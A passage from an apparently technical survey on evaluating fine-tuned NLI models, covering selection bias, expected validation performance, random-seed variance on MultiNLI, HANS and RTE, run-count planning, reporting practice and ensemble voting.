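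The same can happen to a test set. In the notes' example, a researcher compares the chosen nearest-neighbour classifier with a neural network on the test set, and keeps the network because it does better there. The researcher has now used the test set to select a model, so the network's test error is biased too. A data set gives a fair score only if its labels did not influence the choice. For the same reason, a developer that tries several private variants on a leaderboard and publishes only the best will tend to report too high a score.

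A score on fresh test data is an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's true score, but it tends to understate the best candidate's, because the team may not have chosen the best one. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that, in most cases of interest, no estimator of the best candidate's true score is unbiased for every possible set of candidates. A tuned model's win over a baseline is therefore more convincing when the estimate of its score tends to be too low than when it tends to be too high, because upward bias alone may explain the win.

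A fresh test set does not remove the advantage of greater compute. Suppose two teams train the same kind of BERT model, one with 5 runs and the other with 100, and each submits its best run. If half the variance in scores between runs reflects real differences in accuracy, the second team's model will be 0.16 points more accurate on average on any test set. Someone choosing a model to use should prefer it. But a reader who takes the leaderboard as a ranking of designs would wrongly conclude that the second team's design is better, when both teams used the same one.

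If both teams instead report their scores on the development set they used for selection, the expected gap doubles to 0.32 points, and half of it is luck. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many candidates each team tried and how much the candidates' scores varied. Some bias remains even when both teams try the same number of candidates, because the model whose scores vary more from run to run gains more from selection.

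The simplest way to remove the upward bias from model selection is to choose the model on one half of the development set and report its accuracy on the other half. For a BERT model with about 84% accuracy on MultiNLI's matched section, this raises the standard error from 0.37 to 0.52 percentage points.

### Search budget as a confound

Few papers report enough for readers to judge the effect of the hyperparameter search. Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 experimental papers from EMNLP 2018 and found that 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values. Only 24% reported development accuracy, 10% the number of trials, and 8% the ranges searched. Development scores are useful even when a test score exists, because other researchers can check a new implementation against them without using up leaderboard submissions.

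If two models had different search budgets and the one with the smaller budget won, the result is still valid, since a larger budget would not have hurt that model. If the one with the larger budget won, the reason could be its design, its budget or both.

Giving both models the same number of trials does not make the comparison entirely fair. The models may have different hyperparameters, and one run may take much more compute for one model than for the other. Researchers also know from experience which settings suit an established model, so they can search a narrower range than they could for a new one.

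### Expected validation performance

Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting a curve instead of a single best score. For each number of trials n, the curve gives the expected development accuracy of the best of n trials. They call this expected validation performance ("validation set" is another name for a development set). The scores from one random search are enough to estimate the whole curve, so it takes no extra training.

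Let V be the score of a single trial and Vₙ* the best of n independent trials. The best score is at most v only if all n scores are, so

P(Vₙ* ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ

The probability that the best score is exactly v is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ. Multiplying this by v and adding up over all the observed scores gives the estimate

Ê[Vₙ*] = Σ v · (P̂(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P̂(V < v)ⁿ)

where P̂ is the share of observed scores that meet the condition. For a search of B trials with scores sorted from lowest (v₁) to highest (v_B), this becomes

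Σ vᵢ · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

This formula assumes independent trials, so it suits random search and repeated seeds but not manual or adaptive search. Unlike the best-of-k formula, it does not assume that scores are normal or that candidates are equally good. The curve starts at the average score for n = 1 and cannot rise above the best score observed, so it cannot predict what a larger search would find.

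The curve corrects for compute but not for selection bias. Every point after the first is the expected score of the best run on the same data used to select it, so chance inflates the score. Comparing two models at equal n is fair, but their test scores will probably be lower than the scores on their curves.

### The correction and the reply

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average for every n above 1, unless all trials get the same score. The formula is equivalent to drawing n scores from the B observed ones with replacement. It can therefore draw the same trial twice, and the repeat adds no new chance of a high score. Their unbiased version averages the best score over every possible set of n different trials:

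Σ vᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(B, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The i-th lowest score is the best in a set of n only if the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 scores below it.

For three runs that score 84.0, 84.2 and 84.6, with n = 2, the original formula gives the scores weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, for an estimate of 84.40. The corrected formula gives them weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which raises the estimate to 84.47.

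The bias can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Tang and colleagues simulated searches for two document classifiers, using score distributions fitted to real results. With 25 trials per model, the original formula on average put the wrong classifier ahead for n between 20 and 25. They also tested bootstrap confidence intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed scores. With 50 trials and n = 20, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

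The original team replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). They accepted that their formula was biased but showed that the unbiased one varies more from search to search. In simulated searches of 30 trials, the original formula had the smaller average squared error. They also ran 100 real trials of each of two sentiment classifiers and repeatedly drew smaller searches of 15 to 30 trials from those trials. With the unbiased formula, the worse classifier ranked first more often, so they recommend the original.

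That last test used only n = B, the number of trials, where the unbiased formula is weakest. There it returns the highest observed score, so the comparison depends on one run per model. For n well below B, the two formulas give similar results. The larger problem is that neither formula measures the curve's uncertainty.

### Tuned entailment models

For their NLI example, Dodge and colleagues used SciTail, an entailment data set derived from science questions. SciTail's creators had compared four models and concluded that their own, DGEM, which represents the hypothesis as a graph, was the best. The others were ESIM, a simpler attention model called DAM, and a baseline that measures overlap in short word sequences.

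Dodge and colleagues ran 100 random trials of each model and calculated how many it took for the expected best score to match the published one. The overlap baseline needed two trials and DGEM needed 20. Trials averaged 137 seconds for the baseline and 1,015 seconds for DGEM, so the baseline needed less than five minutes of computing time and DGEM more than five and a half hours.

The order of the models changed with the number of trials. After all 100 trials, the best development accuracy was 82.8% for ESIM, 82.7% for DAM and 81.2% for both DGEM and the overlap baseline, so DGEM no longer came first. This does not prove that ESIM is better than DGEM. The SciTail paper had not described its hyperparameter search, so Dodge and colleagues had to choose the ranges themselves, and other ranges might have favoured a different model. They also report no test scores, and each of these figures is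 the best of 100 trials, measured on the same data used to select it.

Lourie and colleagues got a clearer answer from their MultiNLI searches, partly because their method adds confidence bands to the curve. They first calculate bands for the distribution of a single trial's score, then raise these to the power n to get bands for the best of n trials. They plot the median best score instead of the mean, so half of all searches would do better than the curve and half worse.

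With 48 trials each, DeBERTaV3 outperformed DeBERTa on the matched development set, and the models' 80% confidence bands were clearly separated. Lourie and colleagues concluded that the evidence for DeBERTaV3 was strong at every budget. A larger search therefore cannot explain its lead.

In the full set of 1,024 trials on MultiNLI, DeBERTaV3 reached high accuracy after about six trials and nearly levelled off after 12 to 24, although it kept improving very slowly into the hundreds. Tuning the number of passes was probably unnecessary, since one or two were too few and three or four were enough. Measuring the curve takes much more work than finding a good model, because the bands need about six trials for each point on the curve, so the 48 trials gave useful upper limits only as far as the best of about eight.

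### Seeds and early stopping on RTE

RTE is also an NLI task, but it has only two labels and about 2,500 training pairs. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the large version of BERT on it 625 times in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They used the same hyperparameters each time and ran every combination of 25 seeds for the classifier's starting weights and 25 seeds for the order of the training data. The best run scored 77.3% on the development set, while earlier papers had reported 70.0% and 70.4% for the same model.

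Changing only the seed improved the score by seven points, more than many new designs do, but on 277 pairs that is only about 20 more correct answers. For a model at 70%, the standard error on this set is 2.8 points. If 625 models all had a true accuracy of 70% and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best score would still be about 2.8 × √0.5 × 3.1 = 6 points too high, since c_k is about 3.1 for 625 candidates. The correlation is a guess, but the calculation shows that luck could account for most of the improvement.

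Some runs, however, failed during training and ended near 53%, the score for always predicting the more common label. These failures partly explain the high standard deviation across runs, 6.9 points. Choosing by development accuracy has the benefit of avoiding failed runs. Dodge and colleagues report no test scores, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 77.3% would remain on new pairs.

The same problem affects their advice on how often to evaluate. They compared evaluating once at the end of training, once after each of the three passes, and ten times per pass. More frequent evaluation led to higher expected development scores, so they recommend it. But the extra checkpoints raise the best development score even if none of them is truly better than the final one. Only scores on separate data could show whether the extra evaluations found better models.

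Dodge and colleagues also tested a way to spend less on bad seeds. The team starts t runs, pauses them after a fraction f of training, and finishes only the p runs with the highest development accuracy. The cost, measured in complete runs, is

t · f + p · (1 − f)

For example, a team with a budget of 20 complete runs can start 41, pause them all after 30% of training and finish only the best 11, because 41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20. These were the best values for that budget on MRPC, a GLUE paraphrase task.

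Early stopping works on RTE because partway through the first pass, the ranking of runs is already close to the final one, and failed runs are often easy to spot. The improvements over running every seed to the end were small but fairly consistent across the four tasks in the study. They are probably somewhat overstated, because Dodge and colleagues picked the best values of t, f and p using the same runs they measured the improvement on.

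The method may help less on MultiNLI, which has almost six times as many training examples as the largest of the four tasks. On that task, with 67,000 examples, the ranking predicted the final one well only after two of the three passes.

### Does choosing a checkpoint beat keeping the last one?

The best evidence on checkpoint choice comes from outside NLI. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) fine-tuned LLMs on mathematics and commonsense questions. Each run had 10 to 31 checkpoints, and in a typical run the best was 3.5 points more accurate than the worst. They chose checkpoints using different amounts of development data and measured the accuracy of the chosen checkpoints on separate test questions.

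The main analysis covers 60 mathematics runs, with 305 to 313 development examples. Chang and colleagues then trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, using 1,024 development examples and a procedure fixed in advance. The table shows the average differences in test accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Mathematics (points) | Commonsense (points) |
|---|---|---|
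| Choosing with all development examples instead of 32 | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) |
| Choosing by accuracy instead of by loss | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) |
| Choosing by accuracy instead of keeping the last checkpoint | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |

More development data led to better choices, and accuracy was a better criterion than loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the reference answer. But neither result shows that choosing a checkpoint was better than using the last one. With only 32 mathematics examples, the chosen checkpoint scored 0.31 points lower than the last one on average, though the interval for that difference just includes zero. Adding examples therefore mostly made up for this deficit. Choosing by loss was worse than using the last checkpoint, by 0.70 points in mathematics and 0.96 in commonsense.

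It is unclear whether choosing a checkpoint by accuracy is better than using the last one. The interval for mathematics includes both a gain and a loss of about a third of a point. The average also hides differences between the 19 training set-ups, which combined different models, data sets and training methods. Choosing by accuracy helped in nine of them and hurt in ten.

Chang and colleagues also measured how much a score rises when the same questions are used to select and evaluate a checkpoint, which they call same-item optimism. They split the test questions into two halves, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. Over 75 runs and 200 random splits per run, the chosen checkpoint was ahead by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. The optimism is the difference between these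 two leads, 1.29 points when calculated before rounding (interval 1.01 to 1.59), which means nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

These figures do not apply directly to NLI, where a model picks one of three labels instead of generating an answer. Same-item optimism also depends on the amount of data. The halves contained 250 to 2,000 questions. The smallest were about the size of RTE's development set, and MultiNLI's matched development set is about five times as large as the largest. The optimism should therefore be well below 1.29 points on MultiNLI, but it could be as large or larger on RTE. An NLI team can measure it without further training by splitting its development set the same way and scoring both the chosen checkpoint and the last one.

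## How much scores change with the random seed

Changing only the random seed typically moves a fine-tuned BERT model's accuracy on MultiNLI by about a quarter of a percentage point. On challenge sets the same change can move accuracy by several points, and on some parts of one such set, HANS, by more than 50 points. At least half of the variance on MultiNLI seems to be noise from the limited number of test items, but on HANS nearly all of it reflects real differences between the models. Because scores vary more on HANS, detecting a one-point difference there takes nearly 50 runs per model, while five runs are enough to detect a half-point difference on MultiNLI.

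### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Each run made three passes through the training data. Scores on the matched development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. That range fits a standard deviation of 0.24 points, since the best and worst of 100 runs should each lie about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean.

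The models also tended to agree, with two of them choosing the same label for 93.1% of the pairs on average. Of the 9,815 pairs, 6,526 were labeled correctly by all 100 models and 526 by none, so the seed made no difference to correctness for 72% of the set. The models split evenly on only eight pairs.

Some of the 526 pairs arguably have the wrong gold label. In one, the premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure but adds "said the report". The gold label is entailment, although the premise mentions no report. Other pairs in this group require counting or knowing roughly how long a forearm is.

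Results on HANS were very different. HANS targets three shortcuts: assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words (lexical overlap), any unbroken run of its words (subsequence), or any complete phrase or clause within it (constituent). The table covers pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a model that always follows the shortcut scores zero.

| Non-entailed HANS pairs | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
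|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Lexical overlap: prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Lexical overlap: relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Lexical overlap: conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Lexical overlap: passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| All subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| All constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

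The swapped pairs are among the simplest in HANS. "The senators mentioned the artist" does not entail "The artist mentioned the senators", and recognizing this only requires telling the subject from the object. Yet one model got none of these pairs right, and another got two thirds of them right.

Sampling noise cannot explain such a range, because the standard error of one model's score on the 5,000 non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS is only about 0.6 points. The better models also weren't simply less likely to answer "entailment" regardless of the pair, since all 100 models scored between 93% and 98% on the lexical-overlap pairs where entailment is correct.

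A score can be stable across seeds and still be bad. All 100 models failed on the passives, so their scores there barely varied with the seed.

A team that trained a single BERT model could have reported anywhere from 0% to 66% on the swapped pairs. If it then tried a new training method, again with one run, an apparent gain of 20 or 30 points might come from the seed alone. McCoy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training can reach many different solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches.

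### Splitting the variance

Arithmetic partly explains the contrast. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with ten seeds each on SNLI and MultiNLI combined. They tested the final checkpoints on 15 NLI sets and split the variance of each accuracy into two parts.

Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run labels item i correctly and 0 if it does not. Accuracy on N items is then

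A = (1/N) Σ Cᵢ

Each Cᵢ varies from seed to seed. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances between all its terms, so

Var(A) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

When i and j are the same item, the covariance is just the variance of Cᵢ. Every pair of different items appears twice in the double sum. Separating the two cases gives

Var(A) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

where the last sum runs over pairs with i < j.

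The first term is the variance that would remain if each answer changed independently of the others. If a share pᵢ of runs get item i right, Var(Cᵢ) is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/4, so the whole term is at most 1/(4N). With 10,000 items, this term alone can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. The second term measures how much the answers to different items change together. It isn't limited to 1/(4N), because the number of pairs of items grows almost as fast as N².

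McCoy and colleagues' models agreed on 93.1% of pairs, which lets us check the first term. The probability that exactly one of two runs gets item i right is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This can happen only when the runs choose different labels, which they did for 6.9% of pairs, so the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is at most 0.0345. The independent part of the standard deviation is therefore at most √(0.0345/9,815), or 0.19 points. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.18 for their own BERT runs.

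Their results for base-size BERT are below. All three figures are square roots of variances, in percentage points, so their squares add up. On the matched set, for example, 0.18² + 0.16² is about 0.24².

| Test set | Items | Total | Independent part | Covariance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 9,832 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
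| Stress test, word overlap | 9,815 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Stress test, numerical | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| EQUATE, natural text | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

The stress tests are challenge sets modified from MultiNLI, and EQUATE tests reasoning about quantities. The independent part of the variance is smaller on HANS than on MultiNLI because HANS has three times as many items. Covariance accounts for about 99% of the variance on both HANS and the numerical stress test, compared with 44% on the MultiNLI matched set.

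Scores on MultiNLI's mismatched set are as stable across random seeds as scores on the matched set. A shift to new genres does not by itself make scores depend heavily on the seed, at least when the shift is as mild as MultiNLI's.

Reporting only overall HANS accuracy makes a model look much steadier across seeds than it is on the pairs that matter most, the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. These are one sixth of HANS, so a 12-point standard deviation on them adds only about 2 points to the spread of the overall score.

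### Why templated items move together

Four swapped pairs might come from the same template, such as the senators and the artist, or a doctor visiting a lawyer. If half of all runs learn to use word order and get all four right, while the other half use only which words are present and get all four wrong, then each item has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the covariance of any two items is also 0.25.

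The first term in the formula is 4 × 0.25/16 = 0.0625, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 25 points. There are six pairs of different items, so the second term is 2 × 6 × 0.25/16 = 0.1875. The total is 0.25, which gives the standard deviation of 50 points expected when every run scores either 0% or 100%.

Generating 1,000 such items from the template instead of four reduces the independent part to 1.6 points, but the total stays at 50 because each run has still learned either one rule or the other.

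Accuracy on the 1,000 swapped pairs in HANS averaged 19% across McCoy and colleagues' models, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The score on these templated pairs varied with the seed about as much as it would on a test of five equally hard, independent items, since √(0.19 × 0.81/5) is about 0.18.

Results on two items can also move together when the items have different templates and different answers. In one of the most strongly linked pairs of HANS items in Zhou and colleagues' BERT runs, one premise begins "Though the author encouraged the lawyer", which entails that the author encouraged the lawyer. The other premise says that a lawyer thought that some senators supported a manager, which does not entail that they did. The covariance was 0.278, the highest possible with ten runs, so five runs must have got both items right and the other five both wrong. A general preference for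 one label would have moved the two results in opposite directions, because the correct labels differ. The runs seem to have differed in how they treated clauses inside longer sentences.

Zhou and colleagues found lower covariance in challenge sets drawn from natural text. BERT's standard deviation was 0.66 points on the natural part of EQUATE and 3.47 on the synthetic part, even though the synthetic part has six times as many items. The synthetic part consists mostly of the same stress test as the numerical result in the table, so the two results are not independent.

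### Stronger models are not steadier

The means and standard deviations below come from the same experiment, with ten runs of each model.

| Model | MultiNLI matched (%) | HANS (%) | Numerical stress test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.38 ± 0.32 | 49.89 ± 0.15 | 21.02 ± 1.00 |
| BERT-base | 84.72 ± 0.24 | 62.31 ± 1.51 | 39.02 ± 3.76 |
| BERT-large | 86.62 ± 0.17 | 72.42 ± 1.78 | 49.56 ± 4.20 |
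| RoBERTa-base | 87.64 ± 0.12 | 72.45 ± 1.02 | 52.80 ± 3.39 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.04 ± 0.17 | 75.90 ± 0.99 | 61.27 ± 5.25 |

RoBERTa-large was the most accurate of these models on all three sets and the least stable on the numerical one. Its standard deviation there was about 31 times that on MultiNLI. Zhou and colleagues' main figure is 27 times, because they adjust for the numerical set's smaller size. ESIM was the most stable model on HANS, but it scored 50%, the same as a model that always answers "entailment".

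Scores were also unstable within a single run. Zhou and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 updates, and accuracy on the numerical test could change sharply from one checkpoint to the next while MultiNLI accuracy barely moved. The final score on such a test therefore depends partly on when training stops.

### How much of the spread is real

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, proved that the variance of test accuracy across seeds overestimates, on average, the variance of true accuracy. An unbiased estimate of the true variance is

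N/(N − 1) · [Var(A) − (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ)]

The part in square brackets is the covariance term from Zhou and colleagues' split of the variance, so their BERT figures can also be used to estimate how much the models' true accuracy differed. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy is 0.16 points on matched data and 0.09 on mismatched data. Real differences between models therefore account for roughly 44% of the variance in scores on matched data and 20% on mismatched data, though both shares rest on only ten runs. The illustration of selection bias assumed that half of the variance between BERT runs was real, which is, if anything, too high.

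On HANS, almost all of the variance is real in this sense. A run that does well should also do well on new sentences from the same templates, but it may not do well on other kinds of sentences.

Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, the GLUE paraphrase task. For BERT-base, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21. The top 15% of seeds on the validation set were 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so rerunning BERT-base to find a better seed would have been close to useless. For BERT-large, the standard deviations were 2.24 points for test accuracy and an estimated 2.08 for true accuracy. Some of its runs were much worse than others, so trying several seeds and discarding the bad ones would have helped.

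The same paper has evidence that a shift in the data can increase real differences even without templates. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Their true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary validation images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan does not explain why the spread was larger on sketches.

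### Different pretraining seeds

McCoy and colleagues started all their models from one published set of BERT weights, and Zhou and colleagues did the same for their BERT-base runs. Their results show how much fine-tuning varies, but the pretraining that produced those weights also depends on a seed.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) measured the seed's effect in *The MultiBERTs* by pretraining BERT-base 25 times, each time with different initial weights and a different order of text. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. They then fine-tuned each of the 25 models five times per task and compared the predictions.

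| Test set | Agreement, same pretraining seed (%) | Agreement, different pretraining seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| HANS, non-entailed pairs | 88.3 | 81.9 |
| RTE | 74.3 | 73.0 |

The first MultiNLI figure is close to McCoy and colleagues' 93.1%. Sellam and colleagues stress that a new pretraining seed matters more on HANS, where it lowers agreement by 6.4 points, compared with 3.5 on MultiNLI. Disagreements become about 55% more common on both sets, however, so the relative effect is the same. The pretraining seed still affects accuracy much more on HANS, where accuracy on the non-entailed pairs varied by nearly 20 points across seeds.

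On MultiNLI, changing the pretraining seed seems to change which items a model gets right but to have little effect on how many. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, reanalysed 25 models, each with a different pretraining seed. Matched development accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, no larger than the 0.24 that Zhou and colleagues found with a single pretraining seed. All 25 models got the same 64% of the items right.

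Their figures also allow an estimate of the independent part. If p is the mean accuracy and r is the average correlation between two runs' right and wrong answers, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is p(1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.843 and r = 0.66, the independent part of the standard deviation is 0.21 points, which accounts for all of the observed spread. So there is no sign that any of the 25 pretraining seeds gave a truly better MultiNLI model, although 25 runs are too few to rule out small differences.

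For RTE, the same calculation gives an independent part of 2.3 points, compared with a total of 6.1. Most of the variance on RTE is therefore real, as expected on a task where some training runs fail.

### RoBERTa-large and larger models

More recently, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) covered more tasks in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, but omitted MultiNLI because they could not reproduce the original set-up for it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on tasks from GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE. For each task, they measured how often two runs gave the same answer and the spread in accuracy, which they call a variance but calculate as a standard deviation.

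QNLI, a GLUE task about whether a sentence answers a question, has over 100,000 training examples. Accuracy averaged 94.5% with a standard deviation of 0.16 points, and two runs agreed on 96.8% of items. On GLUE's much smaller version of RTE, accuracy averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.47 points, and agreement was 92.8%. Two RTE runs with nearly equal scores therefore gave different answers to about one item in 14. Someone who relies on individual answers, for example to check a claim against a document, would notice the changed answers even if the total score stayed the same.

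RTE also appears in SuperGLUE, where the results were far less stable, with an average of 69.6% and a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Recall, the share of one label's items that a model finds, had a standard deviation of 38 points, which suggests that some runs gave nearly every pair the same answer. The learning rate was twice as high as for the GLUE version, which may explain the instability. If so, the spread across seeds depends on the particular combination of model, task and hyperparameters, and a figure from one set-up may be badly wrong for another. Across all the tasks, Zhou, Savova and Wang found only a weak tendency for larger training sets to give steadier accuracy.

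Few researchers have repeated such experiments with large language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in LLMs, attributes this to the cost of fine-tuning and itself uses only three seeds. The existing results give no reason to think that larger models have eliminated the variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model five times and reports harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

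*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports the closest recent result to NLI. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model with more than 20 billion parameters to reason in Greek, repeating the training three times and changing only the seed. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. On a 1,000-item test of mathematics, common sense and logic, the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises, much like the three NLI labels. On those questions, the runs scored 56.2%, 35.6% and 54.0%.

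The weak run also failed to answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so some of its lost accuracy may come from formatting rather than reasoning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran this check after spending weeks building new training data to raise the score, and every difference they had been trying to interpret was smaller than the gap between seeds.

### How many seeds to run

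The number of runs depends on the standard deviation across seeds, σ, and on the smallest difference worth detecting, Δ. Two means of n runs each differ by chance with a standard error of σ√(2/n). Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula for the number of runs per model:

n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ/Δ)² ≈ 21 · (σ/Δ)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of declaring a difference where there is none at 5%. The 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of size Δ. Halving Δ quadruples the required sample size.

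The table applies this formula to the standard deviations for base-size BERT. The formula assumes σ is known and is unreliable for very small n, so the table shows any result below five as "5".

| Test set | σ (points) | Runs per model to detect 1 point | Runs per model to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI matched | 0.24 | 5 | 5 |
| HANS, overall | 1.51 | 48 | 5 |
| Stress test, numerical | 3.76 | about 300 | 12 |
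| RTE | 6.1 | about 780 | 32 |
| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap | 12 | about 3,000 | about 120 |

On MultiNLI, five runs per model are enough to detect a difference of 0.5 points, but detecting one of 0.2 points would take 31. A reasonable default is five runs for in-domain comparisons and at least ten for challenge sets. On HANS, ten runs per model are enough to reliably detect overall differences of about 2.2 points. Comparisons on RTE and on single HANS categories mostly require an impractical number of runs, so researchers can use those sets only to look for large effects.

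Many published comparisons use only one run per model. A difference between two such scores is unlikely to be due to the seed alone if it exceeds 2.77σ (1.96 × √2 × σ), where σ is the standard deviation of scores across seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies this threshold to speech models. For BERT, the threshold is about 0.7 points on matched MultiNLI, 4 points on HANS and 10 points on the numerical stress test.

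All these counts treat the test items as fixed. More runs give a better estimate of a model's average accuracy on those items, but they do not remove the error from testing on only those items.

Taking the value of σ from another experiment is risky. In the speech experiments, the same kind of model needed more than twice as many seeds with one amount of training data as with another. Estimating σ from a small pilot is safer but imprecise. Knopov and Shvai calculate that after a pilot with five runs of each of two models, the number of runs needed could be anywhere from half to 3.7 times the pilot estimate.

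They tested this on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. When they used a five-run pilot to choose the number of runs, experiments planned for an 80% success rate succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time. Using the upper 80% confidence bound on the pilot's variance raised the rate to 78–80%. With five runs of each model, that means multiplying the pooled standard deviation by about 1.3 before using it in the formula.

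Claiming that two models are equally good takes a different calculation. A non-significant difference between two or three runs is weak evidence of equality, because such a small experiment would miss most differences. Knopov and Shvai instead ask the researcher to choose a margin in advance and then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. For an 80% chance of showing this with a one-point margin, their formula gives three runs per model on MultiNLI, which they advise raising to five, and 636 on RTE. Both figures assume that the two models are equal, so any true difference increases the number of runs needed.

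### Which figures to report

A basic report of seed variation gives the number of runs, the mean, the standard deviation and what the seed controlled. The spread over fine-tuning seeds does not measure how much scores vary between pretraining runs. Researchers need several pretraining runs of each method to claim that one method is better than another, but not to choose which published model to fine-tune.

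Means and standard deviations can mislead when some runs fail. The average of two runs near 76% and one near 69% is about 74%, which describes none of them. It is easy to list every score when there are only a few runs, and when there are more, it is worth adding the lowest and highest scores to the mean and standard deviation. Researchers who exclude failed runs should state how they defined failure and how many runs failed. HANS results need to be reported separately for each category because the overall score hides large differences between categories.

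Zhou, Nie and colleagues recommend also reporting the independent and covariance parts of the variance. A large independent part means individual answers are unstable. If the covariance part is large, whole groups of items change together, so adding similar items to the test will not make the score steadier.

Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap to estimate a single margin of error that covers both seeds and test items. It repeatedly samples the seeds and the test items with replacement and recalculates the average accuracy each time. The spread of these averages estimates the total uncertainty. When two methods start from the same pretraining seeds, drawing the same seeds and items for both removes much of the shared noise. Using the Multi-Bootstrap with only five pretraining seeds, they showed that doubling the length of BERT's pretraining raised MultiNLI accuracy from 83.7%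 to 84.4%. A larger gain on RTE, from 64.4% to 65.5%, could still have been due to chance.

Both methods require a record of which items each run got right, not only its total score. Publishing every run's predictions after training takes almost no extra work and lets other researchers calculate these figures without retraining the models.

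## Voting over several training runs

Combining four to six separately trained copies of an NLI model has usually added between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points on SNLI and MultiNLI, more than a team can expect to gain by picking its best copy. The gain is small because the copies mostly make the same mistakes. On challenge sets where most copies are wrong, a majority vote should do worse than a typical copy, though the closest experiment gives this only weak support. An ensemble also takes several times as much computation to run, and when a table mixes ensembles with single models, readers can mistake the effect of voting for that of a better model design.

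### Three ways to combine predictions

For each pair of sentences, an NLI model assigns a probability to each of the three labels and predicts the most probable one. In majority voting, each run's prediction counts as one vote, and the label with the most votes wins. Probability averaging takes the mean of the runs' probabilities for each label and picks the label with the highest mean. Weighted averaging does the same but gives more weight to some runs, usually those with better development accuracy.

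The three methods can give different results. In the invented example below, the weights are 0.5 for run A, 0.3 for run B and 0.2 for run C.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | entailment |
| Run B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | entailment |
| Run C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | neutral |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | 0 votes | entailment |
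| Plain average | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | neutral |
| Weighted average | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | entailment |

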